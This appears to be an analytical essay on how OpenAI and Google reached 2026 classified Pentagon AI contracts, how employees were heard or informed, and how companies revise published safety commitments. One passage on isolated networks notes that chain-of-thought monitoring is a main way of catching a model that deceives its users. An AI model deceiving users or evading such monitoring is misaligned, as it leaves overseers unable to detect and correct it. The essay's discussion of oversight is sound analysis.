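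Barak argues that a safety stack doesn't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because mass surveillance involves so many requests. That works if the filter misses requests more or less at random. But a filter that can't tell American messages from foreign ones will keep missing requests for the same reason, so a larger number of them doesn't make it more likely to catch one. Barak thought it too soon to declare victory, since the true test would be the safeguards OpenAI had yet to build. He would have preferred that some other company did this kind of work.

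In keeping with Altman's stated aim of calming the dispute, OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. According to Briefly's *Scoop*, Altman remarked in internal messages that it was strange to work so hard to "save" a rival whose chief executive, he believed, had spent years trying to destroy OpenAI. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz believes that Altman did want to calm the dispute, but that signing so quickly was a mistake and OpenAI did not fully understand the deal.

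The haste may have had the opposite effect. Frenkel and colleagues report that Michael already had the OpenAI framework when Anthropic's deadline passed, with the Pentagon and Anthropic only a few words apart. Without that alternative, the Pentagon would have had more reason to give Anthropic another day.

### What employees thought

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported that 96 OpenAI employees signed an open letter before the deal. They asked management to "continue to refuse" demands to use OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. They did not ask it to avoid working with the Pentagon, and Altman could argue that the contract gave them what they wanted.

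Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, objected to the deal itself. "i personally don't think this deal was worth it," he posted on the Monday morning, though he later added that he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. An employee who spoke anonymously to Gold said that many colleagues respected Anthropic's stand and also saw the need to support the government, but felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important contract. Others were irritated that outsiders treated Anthropic as heroic despite its own years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir.

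Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the wording Altman announced that Monday. She later shared legal analyses that supported the company and others that criticised it. Some of her colleagues wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report to concerned employees, according to Nolan. OpenAI has said that government rules prevent it from publishing the whole text. That is a weaker objection to a review by lawyers than to publication, since a lawyer with a security clearance could read the contract privately.

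Noam Brown, one of OpenAI's best-known researchers, eventually backed the revised contract. The Decoder reported that he thought the original wording had left too many questions open and believed people should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies. According to Fortune (2026), he had learned from Mulligan that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of American law that generally governs covert intelligence gathering. So even a prominent researcher seems to have learned a basic fact about the contract's scope by word of mouth.

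None of this shows what the typical employee thought. OpenAI has thousands of staff, and most of them said nothing in public.

### The amendment of 2 March

Answering questions on Saturday, Mulligan conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", but maintained that the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. Data brokers sell Americans' location records and browsing histories, and the original clause restricted only the monitoring of "private information".

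On Monday Altman announced new wording to deal with this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had approached Michael to rework the contract, and that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. The new wording prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data. Mulligan said that three Pentagon intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services under the agreement.

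OpenAI has described that exclusion in two ways. On its website, the company says that serving the agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. A new agreement sounds like a separate decision, but a modification could be an amendment that few people at the company ever see. Barak writes that management has promised to announce any such change publicly, which would help if it keeps the promise.

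Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral, but outsiders cannot show that he is wrong without the contract's full text. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calling the new surveillance language "a significant improvement", though Bullock noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

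Altman apologised only for the timing and communication of the agreement. In his post to staff on Monday 2 March, he wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the result looked "opportunistic and sloppy". At the staff meeting the next day, he again called the rush a mistake. He did not say that the original terms had been wrong, or that anyone else should have read them first.

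The amendment shows that criticism worked, since the contract changed within three days on the point that critics had attacked. It is hard to say how much credit employees deserve. Over the same weekend, users were deleting ChatGPT and Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store, so the loss of customers could have prompted the change without pressure from OpenAI's own researchers.

It is also good evidence that review came too late, because purchased data was a foreseeable issue. Frenkel and colleagues report that Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down over it on Friday afternoon. The Pentagon wanted to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, and Anthropic wanted a binding promise not to use Claude for this. OpenAI may not have known, since, according to Mowshowitz, it believed that antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with Anthropic. But a reviewer looking for surveillance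 risks in the draft would very likely have asked about data brokers.

An earlier review might not have won OpenAI the same contract wording. On Monday the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms close to those it had refused Anthropic on Friday. By then the Pentagon had announced that it was cutting off Anthropic, its main supplier of classified AI, and it had a strong interest in keeping the replacement. OpenAI may therefore have had more bargaining power after signing than before. Still, if OpenAI had spotted the gap before signing, it could have chosen whether to hold out for better wording. The critics succeeded by publicly doing a review that OpenAI had either not done or not acted on before it signed.

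### Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned on Saturday 7 March, five days after Altman announced the amendment. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (NPR, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). In reply to another post, she wrote that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" (Engadget, *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense*). She added that such matters were too important "for deals or announcements to be rushed" (The Next Web, *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal*, 2026). She said her decision was about "principle, not people" and expressed deep respect for Altman.

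In these posts Kalinowski alleged that OpenAI announced the deal before working out the limits. She did not say that the contract permitted the uses she feared, that OpenAI had refused her a role in the decision, or that she had asked for one. As a hardware manager in the robotics division, she had no obvious claim to a place in the negotiation.

The evidence partly supports her. Altman had listed the red lines on Thursday and the company published contract clauses on Saturday, so OpenAI did have some guardrails by Friday night. But the surveillance wording needed an addition within three days, and Barak's defence of the deal depends on safeguards that did not exist yet. The amendment did not change the published clause on her other concern, lethal autonomy, which forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

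OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons." It did not say when anyone had settled those terms, which was in effect what she had asked.

### The dispute over refusal rates

In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) raised questions about an earlier stage of the negotiations. The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in a version of the prototype contract labelled P00003. In a separate document that OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same label. The dispute is over whether the version OpenAI agreed to is the one containing the request.

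The phrase comes from a list of OpenAI's deliverables, which included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models for national security that have minimal refusal rates. Heidy Khlaaf thinks this probably means little or no safeguards. A milder interpretation is that the Pentagon wanted a model that would not refuse ordinary military work, as the consumer version of ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. It is unclear from the word "minimal" which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

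OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. The government's account kept changing. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked the publication to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Finally, Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

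Bliss's statement, unlike OpenAI's, is consistent with the clause having been in force from 6 February until the new agreement replaced it on 27 February, since the clause would then no longer be in an active contract. The later version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text under it.

A clerical mistake is still a plausible explanation, and OpenAI's account fits its 28 February statement that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, but that has no bearing on why the government's lawyer confirmed the document and then withdrew that confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, the company deserves credit for catching the problem before signing. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the signed version of P00003 with that definition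 unredacted.

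## What Google's researchers were told before the April 2026 agreement

Google signed its agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). No known message to staff before then mentioned an agreement. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, had about six hours to object after hearing the terms of their company's agreement.

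People inside Google had been arguing about such a deal since February. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned from Google DeepMind, spent two months warning senior colleagues that Google would sign. By his account, they kept telling him that it would not. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* is the fullest record of these exchanges. He does not quote private conversations without permission, and he tells readers that they cannot verify his descriptions and should weight them accordingly.

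### What staff could know by February

At a DeepMind staff meeting in January, Tom Lue, a vice president of global affairs, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, according to a Business Insider report cited by TechSpot. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said he was comfortable with this and argued that Google should help elected governments, giving cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. Employees at the meeting therefore had reason to expect more defence contracts. But neither of Hassabis's examples involves weapons or surveillance, and nothing in the report suggests that he or Lue mentioned "any lawful use".

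Google was already supplying the Pentagon with AI for unclassified systems. Its Gemini chatbot powered the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform when it opened in December 2025, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the department's three million staff, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

Researchers learned the rest from the press. On 26 February, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel about reports that Google was "close" to allowing "all lawful use" of Gemini for classified purposes. According to the same reports, Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work and removed some of the model's restrictions. The message drew more than 125 heart reactions, so at least that many people at DeepMind had seen the outline of the eventual deal in a colleague's post about the news two months before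 it was signed.

### Turner's attempts to reach the executives

Turner began his campaign in early February by writing to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, about Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's officers had killed at least two people the month before. Dean suggested that he email Sundar Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner did, and none of them replied.

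This silence is weak evidence about the Pentagon agreement, because the email asked Google to stop working with Homeland Security and did not mention the Pentagon, and people in those jobs leave much of their email unanswered. It is more interesting that Dean, Google's chief scientist, suggested emailing three chief executives when a researcher asked him how to raise an ethical concern about a government contract. If Google had a review process that took such concerns from employees, Dean either did not know of it or did not think it worth recommending.

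In March, Turner wrote a memo predicting that Google would accept the Pentagon's terms, and shared it repeatedly with senior employees. He pointed out that Google had given in to the government when less was at stake, for example by handing a student protester's information to the immigration authorities. It also had many government contracts to lose and antitrust cases to worry about, and its AI principles had become vague (Google had removed their explicit ban on weapons work in 2025). As far as he could tell, he persuaded nobody.

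His prediction was correct, but it wasn't hard to make. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, and Hegseth had told the Pentagon in a January memorandum to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract by early July. Read literally, the memorandum meant Google would have to accept the term or lose the work, which makes the reported confidence of Turner's managers harder to understand.

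On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean in Mountain View and brought a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight. He suggested that Dean lead the review body it described. Dean did not take up the idea. Turner declines to describe the rest of the conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dean disliked the plan, thought it hopeless or was pursuing another one.

Turner then wrote directly to Hassabis, on 1 April. Hassabis did reply, and told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the proposal. What followed, according to Turner's essay, took up most of the time that was left:

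- The two policy staff read his message and did not answer.
- He wrote again a few days later, and one of them referred him to people on their team.
- About a week after that he spoke to the team. They seemed excited about the proposal but said he would not hear back for months.
- He returned to the senior pair, one of whom asked him to send updates as things developed.
- He wrote that the Pentagon's July deadline left too little time, asked them to decide whether Hassabis should see the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply.

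Turner writes in the essay that Hassabis's lieutenants never evaluated the proposal, but in his shorter account for Transformer he mentions "an initial review by relatively junior staff". The two accounts are compatible if "evaluated" means a judgement by the two people Hassabis had named. Turner allows that there may have been "some unknown but legitimate complication".

A research scientist was not entitled to have his contract clauses adopted, and lawyers in the middle of a negotiation would have had good reasons to leave them out. DeepMind's handling of the proposal after its chief executive had asked for an evaluation is harder to justify. A refusal in the first week of April would have taken five minutes to write and left Turner more than three weeks to try something else.

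### What managers told staff

Turner writes that throughout March senior managers kept telling him not to worry, that the leadership cared about these issues too, and that it wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. This is his paraphrase, and he does not name the managers or say how many there were.

Two other reports support Turner, though less firmly than they first seem to. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior management had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon and had urged employees to trust its judgement. Transformer does not name the researcher, who may have been Turner himself, since he was publicly criticising the deal that week and later wrote for the same publication.

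Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at DeepMind in Britain, told Bloomberg under her own name that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she added, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Her account is good independent evidence that the company asked for trust, which is a weaker claim than that managers said it would not sign. A manager who says the company will not sign has made a prediction, or perhaps a promise, that could turn out to be false, and a request for trust contains no such statement.

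On 16 April The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks, reported that Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified systems for all lawful uses. According to Reuters' summary, *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports* (2026), Google had proposed extra language to keep its AI out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The report gave anyone who had relied on the assurances reason to doubt them, but no published account describes a manager going back to staff to correct or qualify them.

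### The day Google signed

By the last weekend of April, hundreds of employees knew about the talks and were signing a letter against them. They asked Pichai to refuse all classified work, and Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their reference to "ongoing negotiations" with the Pentagon. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 of the signatories were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. Some fairly senior people therefore thought on Monday morning that they could still influence the decision.

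Bloomberg published its story about the letter shortly after noon in Washington. The signing came less than four hours later if it took place at 4 p.m. Washington time, or less than seven hours later if it took place at 4 p.m. California time. A classified contract takes longer than an afternoon to negotiate, so the terms were probably final or nearly final before Pichai could have read the letter.

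On the same Monday, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, used a note in the middle of a regular staff newsletter to say that Google strongly supported the field's new "consensus" about "lawful use of AI". Transformer, which obtained the note, reported that it did not mention a deal. Readers who had followed the negotiations could guess what "lawful use" referred to, but others would have had no reason to notice the phrase.

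Turner found out at 11:45 p.m. from a Signal group. Others learned from articles that colleagues passed around after The Information broke the news.

On Tuesday Walker told staff in a memo that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and that its approach to military AI would match that of other leading AI companies. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* reported that he also listed earlier classified projects in cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and veterans' healthcare. The passages it quotes defend military work in general and do not mention Monday's contract. This is consistent with *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), in which an unnamed DeepMind researcher said the memo never explicitly acknowledged the agreement. The researcher added that many staff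 still did not know about the contract a week after Google had signed it.

Google told reporters more than it told employees in Walker's memo. On the day the memo went out, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon.

Employees who followed the news knew that a deal was possible, but not when it would come or what it would allow. The Financial Times found DeepMind researchers shocked by the speed of the decision. Turner had expected Google to sign, but was surprised by how weak the terms were. Transformer called the announcement "a complete surprise" to employees, which is too strong for those who had signed the letter or seen Turner's posts.

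### Google's account

Google describes the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract, which gives the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms. Google says in its public statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), that it is proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI, technology and cloud companies that support national security. It also says it shares a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight.

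Google's silence looks more ordinary if the April 2026 agreement is a routine amendment, since no large company tells its staff about every contract change. But the agreement moved Gemini from unclassified to classified networks, and Google's leaders knew that hundreds of employees objected to that.

Walker also told staff that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems, including for national security, without anyone's permission. This is a fair point about how much difference a refusal by Google would make, but it would be stronger if open models were as good as Gemini for the Pentagon's purposes. If they were, the Pentagon would have had less reason to negotiate for Gemini.

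The contract weakly reflects Google's opposition to the two feared uses. In the wording that The Information published, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" those purposes without appropriate human oversight and control. The contract also states that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to contain some kind of guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but he cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted Google's promise to adjust its safety settings on request with the "full discretion" that OpenAI says it kept.

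### What "API access" means on an isolated network

Turner writes that managers often reassured staff that the Pentagon was only getting API access, which they called "a responsible approach to supporting national security". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The model normally runs in the supplier's data centre, so the supplier can record the requests, scan them for forbidden uses and cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

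Whether Google can see how the Pentagon uses Gemini depends on where the model runs and who may read the logs, not on the API itself. A supplier can install a copy of the model on servers inside a closed network and offer the same API there. The customer's software works the same way, but its requests never leave that network.

Turner guesses that Google delivers servers to a secure government computing cluster with no connection to Google's own. The Next Web states as fact that Google cannot see the queries or the outputs, but it bases this on how isolated networks generally work and cites no clause of the contract.

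Reports of the negotiations give the guess some support. Shopifreaks' *Google is in talks with the Pentagon to allow classified use* (2026) describes talks covering Google Distributed Cloud, a product for running Google's cloud software outside its own data centres, and possibly the first classified use of Google's own AI chips. This account is second-hand, and the two sides may have signed something different from what they discussed. The managers' statement also mentions access "on Google infrastructure", which could mean Google's data centres or Google's machines in a government building.

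Even if Turner is right about the servers, Google could have some view of how they are used, for instance through engineers with security clearances, like those OpenAI has promised. The public record does not show whether Google has arranged this. Google could probably say whether any of its employees can read the logs without revealing anything secret.

As the API argument shows, Google is supplying a general product and has not agreed to build a weapon. It seems to take that distinction seriously, since in February it withdrew from a Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But the staff worried about what the Pentagon might do with a general product. A researcher told the Financial Times that Google's technical experts were especially concerned because they knew the models' limitations and felt they could no longer guarantee that nobody would put the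 models to dangerous uses.

Turner also points out that on an isolated network, the military would have to monitor the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and may not have people trained to do so. Reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to catch a model that is deceiving its users, and Google DeepMind's own safety framework discusses this kind of monitoring. Google may have addressed the problem in the contract or offered training. If it did not, a review by safety researchers before signing could have found this gap, which would be easy to miss without technical training.

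### How much depends on Turner

Turner is the only public source for the unanswered email, the memo, the lunch with Dean and what happened to the proposal. He published the text of his email and of his message to Hassabis, so he is less likely to have misremembered them, but his account is the only public evidence of who replied, what they said and who did not reply. He may also be the only source for the explicit assurance that Google would not sign, if Transformer heard about it from him.

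Reporting that does not rely on him also supports the claim that Google kept its staff uninformed. The Information reported the negotiations and the terms from its own sources, and Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed its account. Axios and the Financial Times each confirmed the "lawful use" wording with people who knew the terms. Bloomberg reported the time of the signing, and a Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg. Transformer and Nolan both reported that Google made no internal announcement. Google did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

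### Why the assurances turned out to be wrong

If Turner has described the assurances accurately, the managers who gave them may not have known about the negotiations. DeepMind builds Gemini, but a separate unit, Google Public Sector, deals with government customers. The policy team's estimate of several months supports this explanation. Turner heard it around mid-April, perhaps two weeks before the signature, and people who knew that a contract was nearly ready are unlikely to have given him that timetable unless they saw no connection between his proposal and the contract. But ignorance is a poor excuse after 16 April, when the negotiations were in the news, and even in March managers could have read the reports that Turner had posted in February.

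Managers may instead have known about the talks and been unable to discuss them. The Pentagon would have expected discretion, and Google had already seen one AI company's negotiations collapse in public. Confidentiality explains why nobody announced the talks, and perhaps why Walker's newsletter was so vague. It cannot explain why a manager would give a positive assurance, because a manager bound to secrecy can decline to comment. It also doesn't explain Tuesday's memo, since Google was by then confirming the amendment to the press.

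A late change in Google's position fits more of the evidence. The deal was still uncertain in mid-March. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after staff protests in 2018. In April Google was still proposing limits on surveillance and weapons. Managers who said in March that Google would not accept "all lawful use" may have been describing its actual negotiating position, or may have believed that a contract with those limits would not count as "all lawful use". Google then accepted a version of the limits that does not bind the Pentagon. However, Google had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work by February, so it had already given up the principle.

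To show that managers deliberately misled staff, someone would have to prove what a particular manager said, when they said it, and that they knew better at the time. Nobody has published evidence of that kind. Turner argues that the managers were wrong but offers no proof that they knew it.

Most likely, people at DeepMind passed on their confidence in Google's leaders without checking whether it was justified, and Google's position then weakened in April. If so, they did not lie, but the company's process still failed, because managers also have a duty to correct an assurance once it stops being true. The managers had eleven days to do so between The Information's first report and the signature, and saying "I no longer know whether that's right" would have been enough.

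### Being heard, being informed and having influence

An employee is heard if someone with authority considers what they say, is informed if the company tells them about a decision in time to respond, and has influence if what they say changes the decision. Turner had lunch with the chief scientist and got a reply from the head of DeepMind. That is more than most research scientists at a company of Google's size could expect, but it did not lead to anyone telling him what was happening.

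| | Heard | Informed by Google before the signature | Influence on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | By Dean and Hassabis; senior policy staff stopped replying | No | No binding term |
| Signatories of the April letter | Google signed within hours | No; they knew of the talks from the press | No binding term |
| Dean | Had direct access to Pichai | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hassabis | Had direct access to Pichai | Unknown | Unknown |

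"No binding term" may understate what the employees achieved. Google's staff had been naming two uses since February, Google tried to exclude those same uses in April, and both appear in the final text. Staff pressure could be the reason, but Anthropic had named the same two uses in a dispute that people across the industry were following, and Google's leaders may have disliked those uses anyway.

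Dean was the most openly critical senior figure. In February he posted that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Staff had also petitioned him to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. According to Transformer, he said nothing publicly about the contract after it was signed. Turner believes Dean could have prevented the deal by threatening to leave, but that is a guess about how Pichai would have reacted. Pichai also had to consider what the Pentagon had just done to Anthropic.

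Hassabis was in a different position, because he had told staff in January that he was comfortable with national security work, and he may have thought the agreement reasonable. Turner describes Hassabis as "at the table" for every contract he discusses, but none of the reports places Hassabis in the Pentagon negotiations. Hassabis once told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up. If he took part in the April negotiations, he either agreed with the terms or lost the argument. Otherwise, the head of the organisation that builds Gemini was not involved when Google gave the Pentagon a right to have the model's safety settings adjusted.

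Both men's roles changed in August. Dean left Google. Turner, who approved, noted that no public information connected Dean's departure with the Pentagon. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and took a new role. He and Pichai announced the change directly to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and Google published the messages on its blog. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) attributes DeepMind's troubles to those three causes.

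## How published commitments are changed

Google deleted its published ban on weapons work fourteen months before it signed its Pentagon agreement in April 2026, so the ban no longer applied. Rewriting the text is the most visible way to change a commitment. A company can also leave the text unchanged and grant a customer an exception, interpret a term more narrowly than readers had assumed, or sign a contract that makes the text irrelevant.

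The table leaves aside any notice that the law requires.

| | Who can do it | Promised notice | How an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the text | Whoever controls the document; for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board | Public notice for Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks; none for Google's AI principles | Compare the page with a saved copy |
| Granting an exception | Staff who approve customers, or the executives above them | Usually none | A leak, a court record or the company's own disclosure |
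| Reinterpreting a term | Whoever applies the policy; at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Usually none | Compare the company's successive decisions under the same wording |
| Signing a contract that overrides the text | The executives who sign | Usually none | Publication or a leak of the contract |

Exceptions are often sensible. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows exemptions for some trusted users. A laboratory developing vaccines may well need one. But readers cannot tell from the policy who holds these exemptions.

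A contract can weaken a published commitment without any change to its text. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who compared Google's contract with OpenAI's, told Nolan that Google's promise to adjust its filters obliges it to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, readers can't rely on Google's public descriptions of Gemini's safeguards to know which ones the version on the Pentagon's network has.

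### Google's AI principles

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It listed four kinds of technology under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. It also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

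On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a shorter set that has no such list.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google kept the weighing of benefits and risks as a general test |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | Removed |
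| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Removed |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles" of both |

Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced the new version in *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post that also covered the company's annual report. They listed three new "core tenets" and gave reasons for the update but did not mention the prohibitions. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), the new text instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

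Google announced that it was changing its principles but did not point out the most important change, the deletion. The Washington Post was the first to spot it, according to The Verge's Weatherbed, and the Internet Archive had kept a copy of the old page. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred AFP to the same blog post (Fortune (2025)). Two weeks later the Office of Senator Markey sent Google a letter criticising its "vague language".

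Hassabis gave his reasons within days, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said capable models were now available from many companies, including Chinese ones, so Google no longer controlled who had the technology. He also thought that democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He said "our values and our intent has not changed," and he remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons.

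In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis in April whether he had compromised. Google had promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that it would not use the company's technology for military purposes, but it was now selling that technology to armed forces. Hassabis said he had not compromised. He acknowledged that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous, but said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

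The two texts partly support him. Google did promise in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks, and said it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom one. But the list had separate entries for weapons and surveillance, which did not depend on that weighing. The 2025 text allows Google to build a weapon designed to injure people if it judges the benefits large enough, which the 2018 text ruled out however large it thought the benefits were.

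So Hassabis was right about Google's method but wrong about its commitments, which an employee needed to know about to judge whether Google might take a weapons contract. His reasons are respectable ones for changing a policy, though the availability of similar models is a weaker reason than geopolitics. If anyone can get a similar model elsewhere, Google's refusal achieves less, but the weapon is just as harmful.

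Google (2026) still describes the revision in neutral terms, writing in its latest report on responsible AI that it had updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". In the 2025 announcement, Google said it would consider whether work needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. This distinction became more important in 2026, when Google managers made much the same one to reassure staff that the Pentagon was only getting API access.

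### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024 OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI rewrote the whole page. It kept a ban on using its services to harm people, including by developing or using weapons, but left out "military and warfare". The company said it rewrote the page to make it clearer. The Intercept reported the omission two days later.

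OpenAI first explained the change by saying it had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as not harming others. Its spokesperson would not say whether all military use counted as harm. Within days the company gave a better reason, which was that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at Davos that the old policy had been essentially a blanket prohibition, and that many people thought it ruled out uses they would welcome.

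A ban on all military use was probably too broad, since it could cover a payroll system or a hospital on an army base. That would justify changing what the policy allowed, but OpenAI presented the January 2024 rewrite as an improvement in clarity. It could have explicitly permitted defensive and administrative work and kept the ban on everything else. Seventeen months later, OpenAI had a Pentagon contract for prototypes with uses that included "warfighting". This does not prove that OpenAI had such a contract in mind when it rewrote the policy, but under the old policy, it would have had to explain itself before signing.

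### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has documented its changes far better than Google or OpenAI did in these cases. It issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026, with one revision in 2024, two in 2025 and five in 2026. It keeps old versions online. The board must approve changes, but the public log of changes does not record votes or objections.

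Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the promise on which the policy's early versions were based, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. Many readers took this as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

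*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the promise's escape clause changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it broadened the clause to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's changelog for that version describes the commitment as maintained and does not mention the broader clause.

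The 2024 revision also followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had several times not met the letter of its own policy. For example, it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. The new version extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Although lengthening a deadline after missing it looks bad, Anthropic reported the lapse itself, and its explanation that frequent testing was crowding out thorough testing is plausible.

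### Two "minor" revisions in 2025

Anthropic described both of its 2025 revisions as minor, but each weakened part of the policy. In March it added a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. The changelog at the back of the policy records the dropped promise. Anthropic's web page of updates leaves it out, though it mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds.

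In May Anthropic changed a security footnote about which attackers its third-level standard, ASL-3, covers. The standard includes protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

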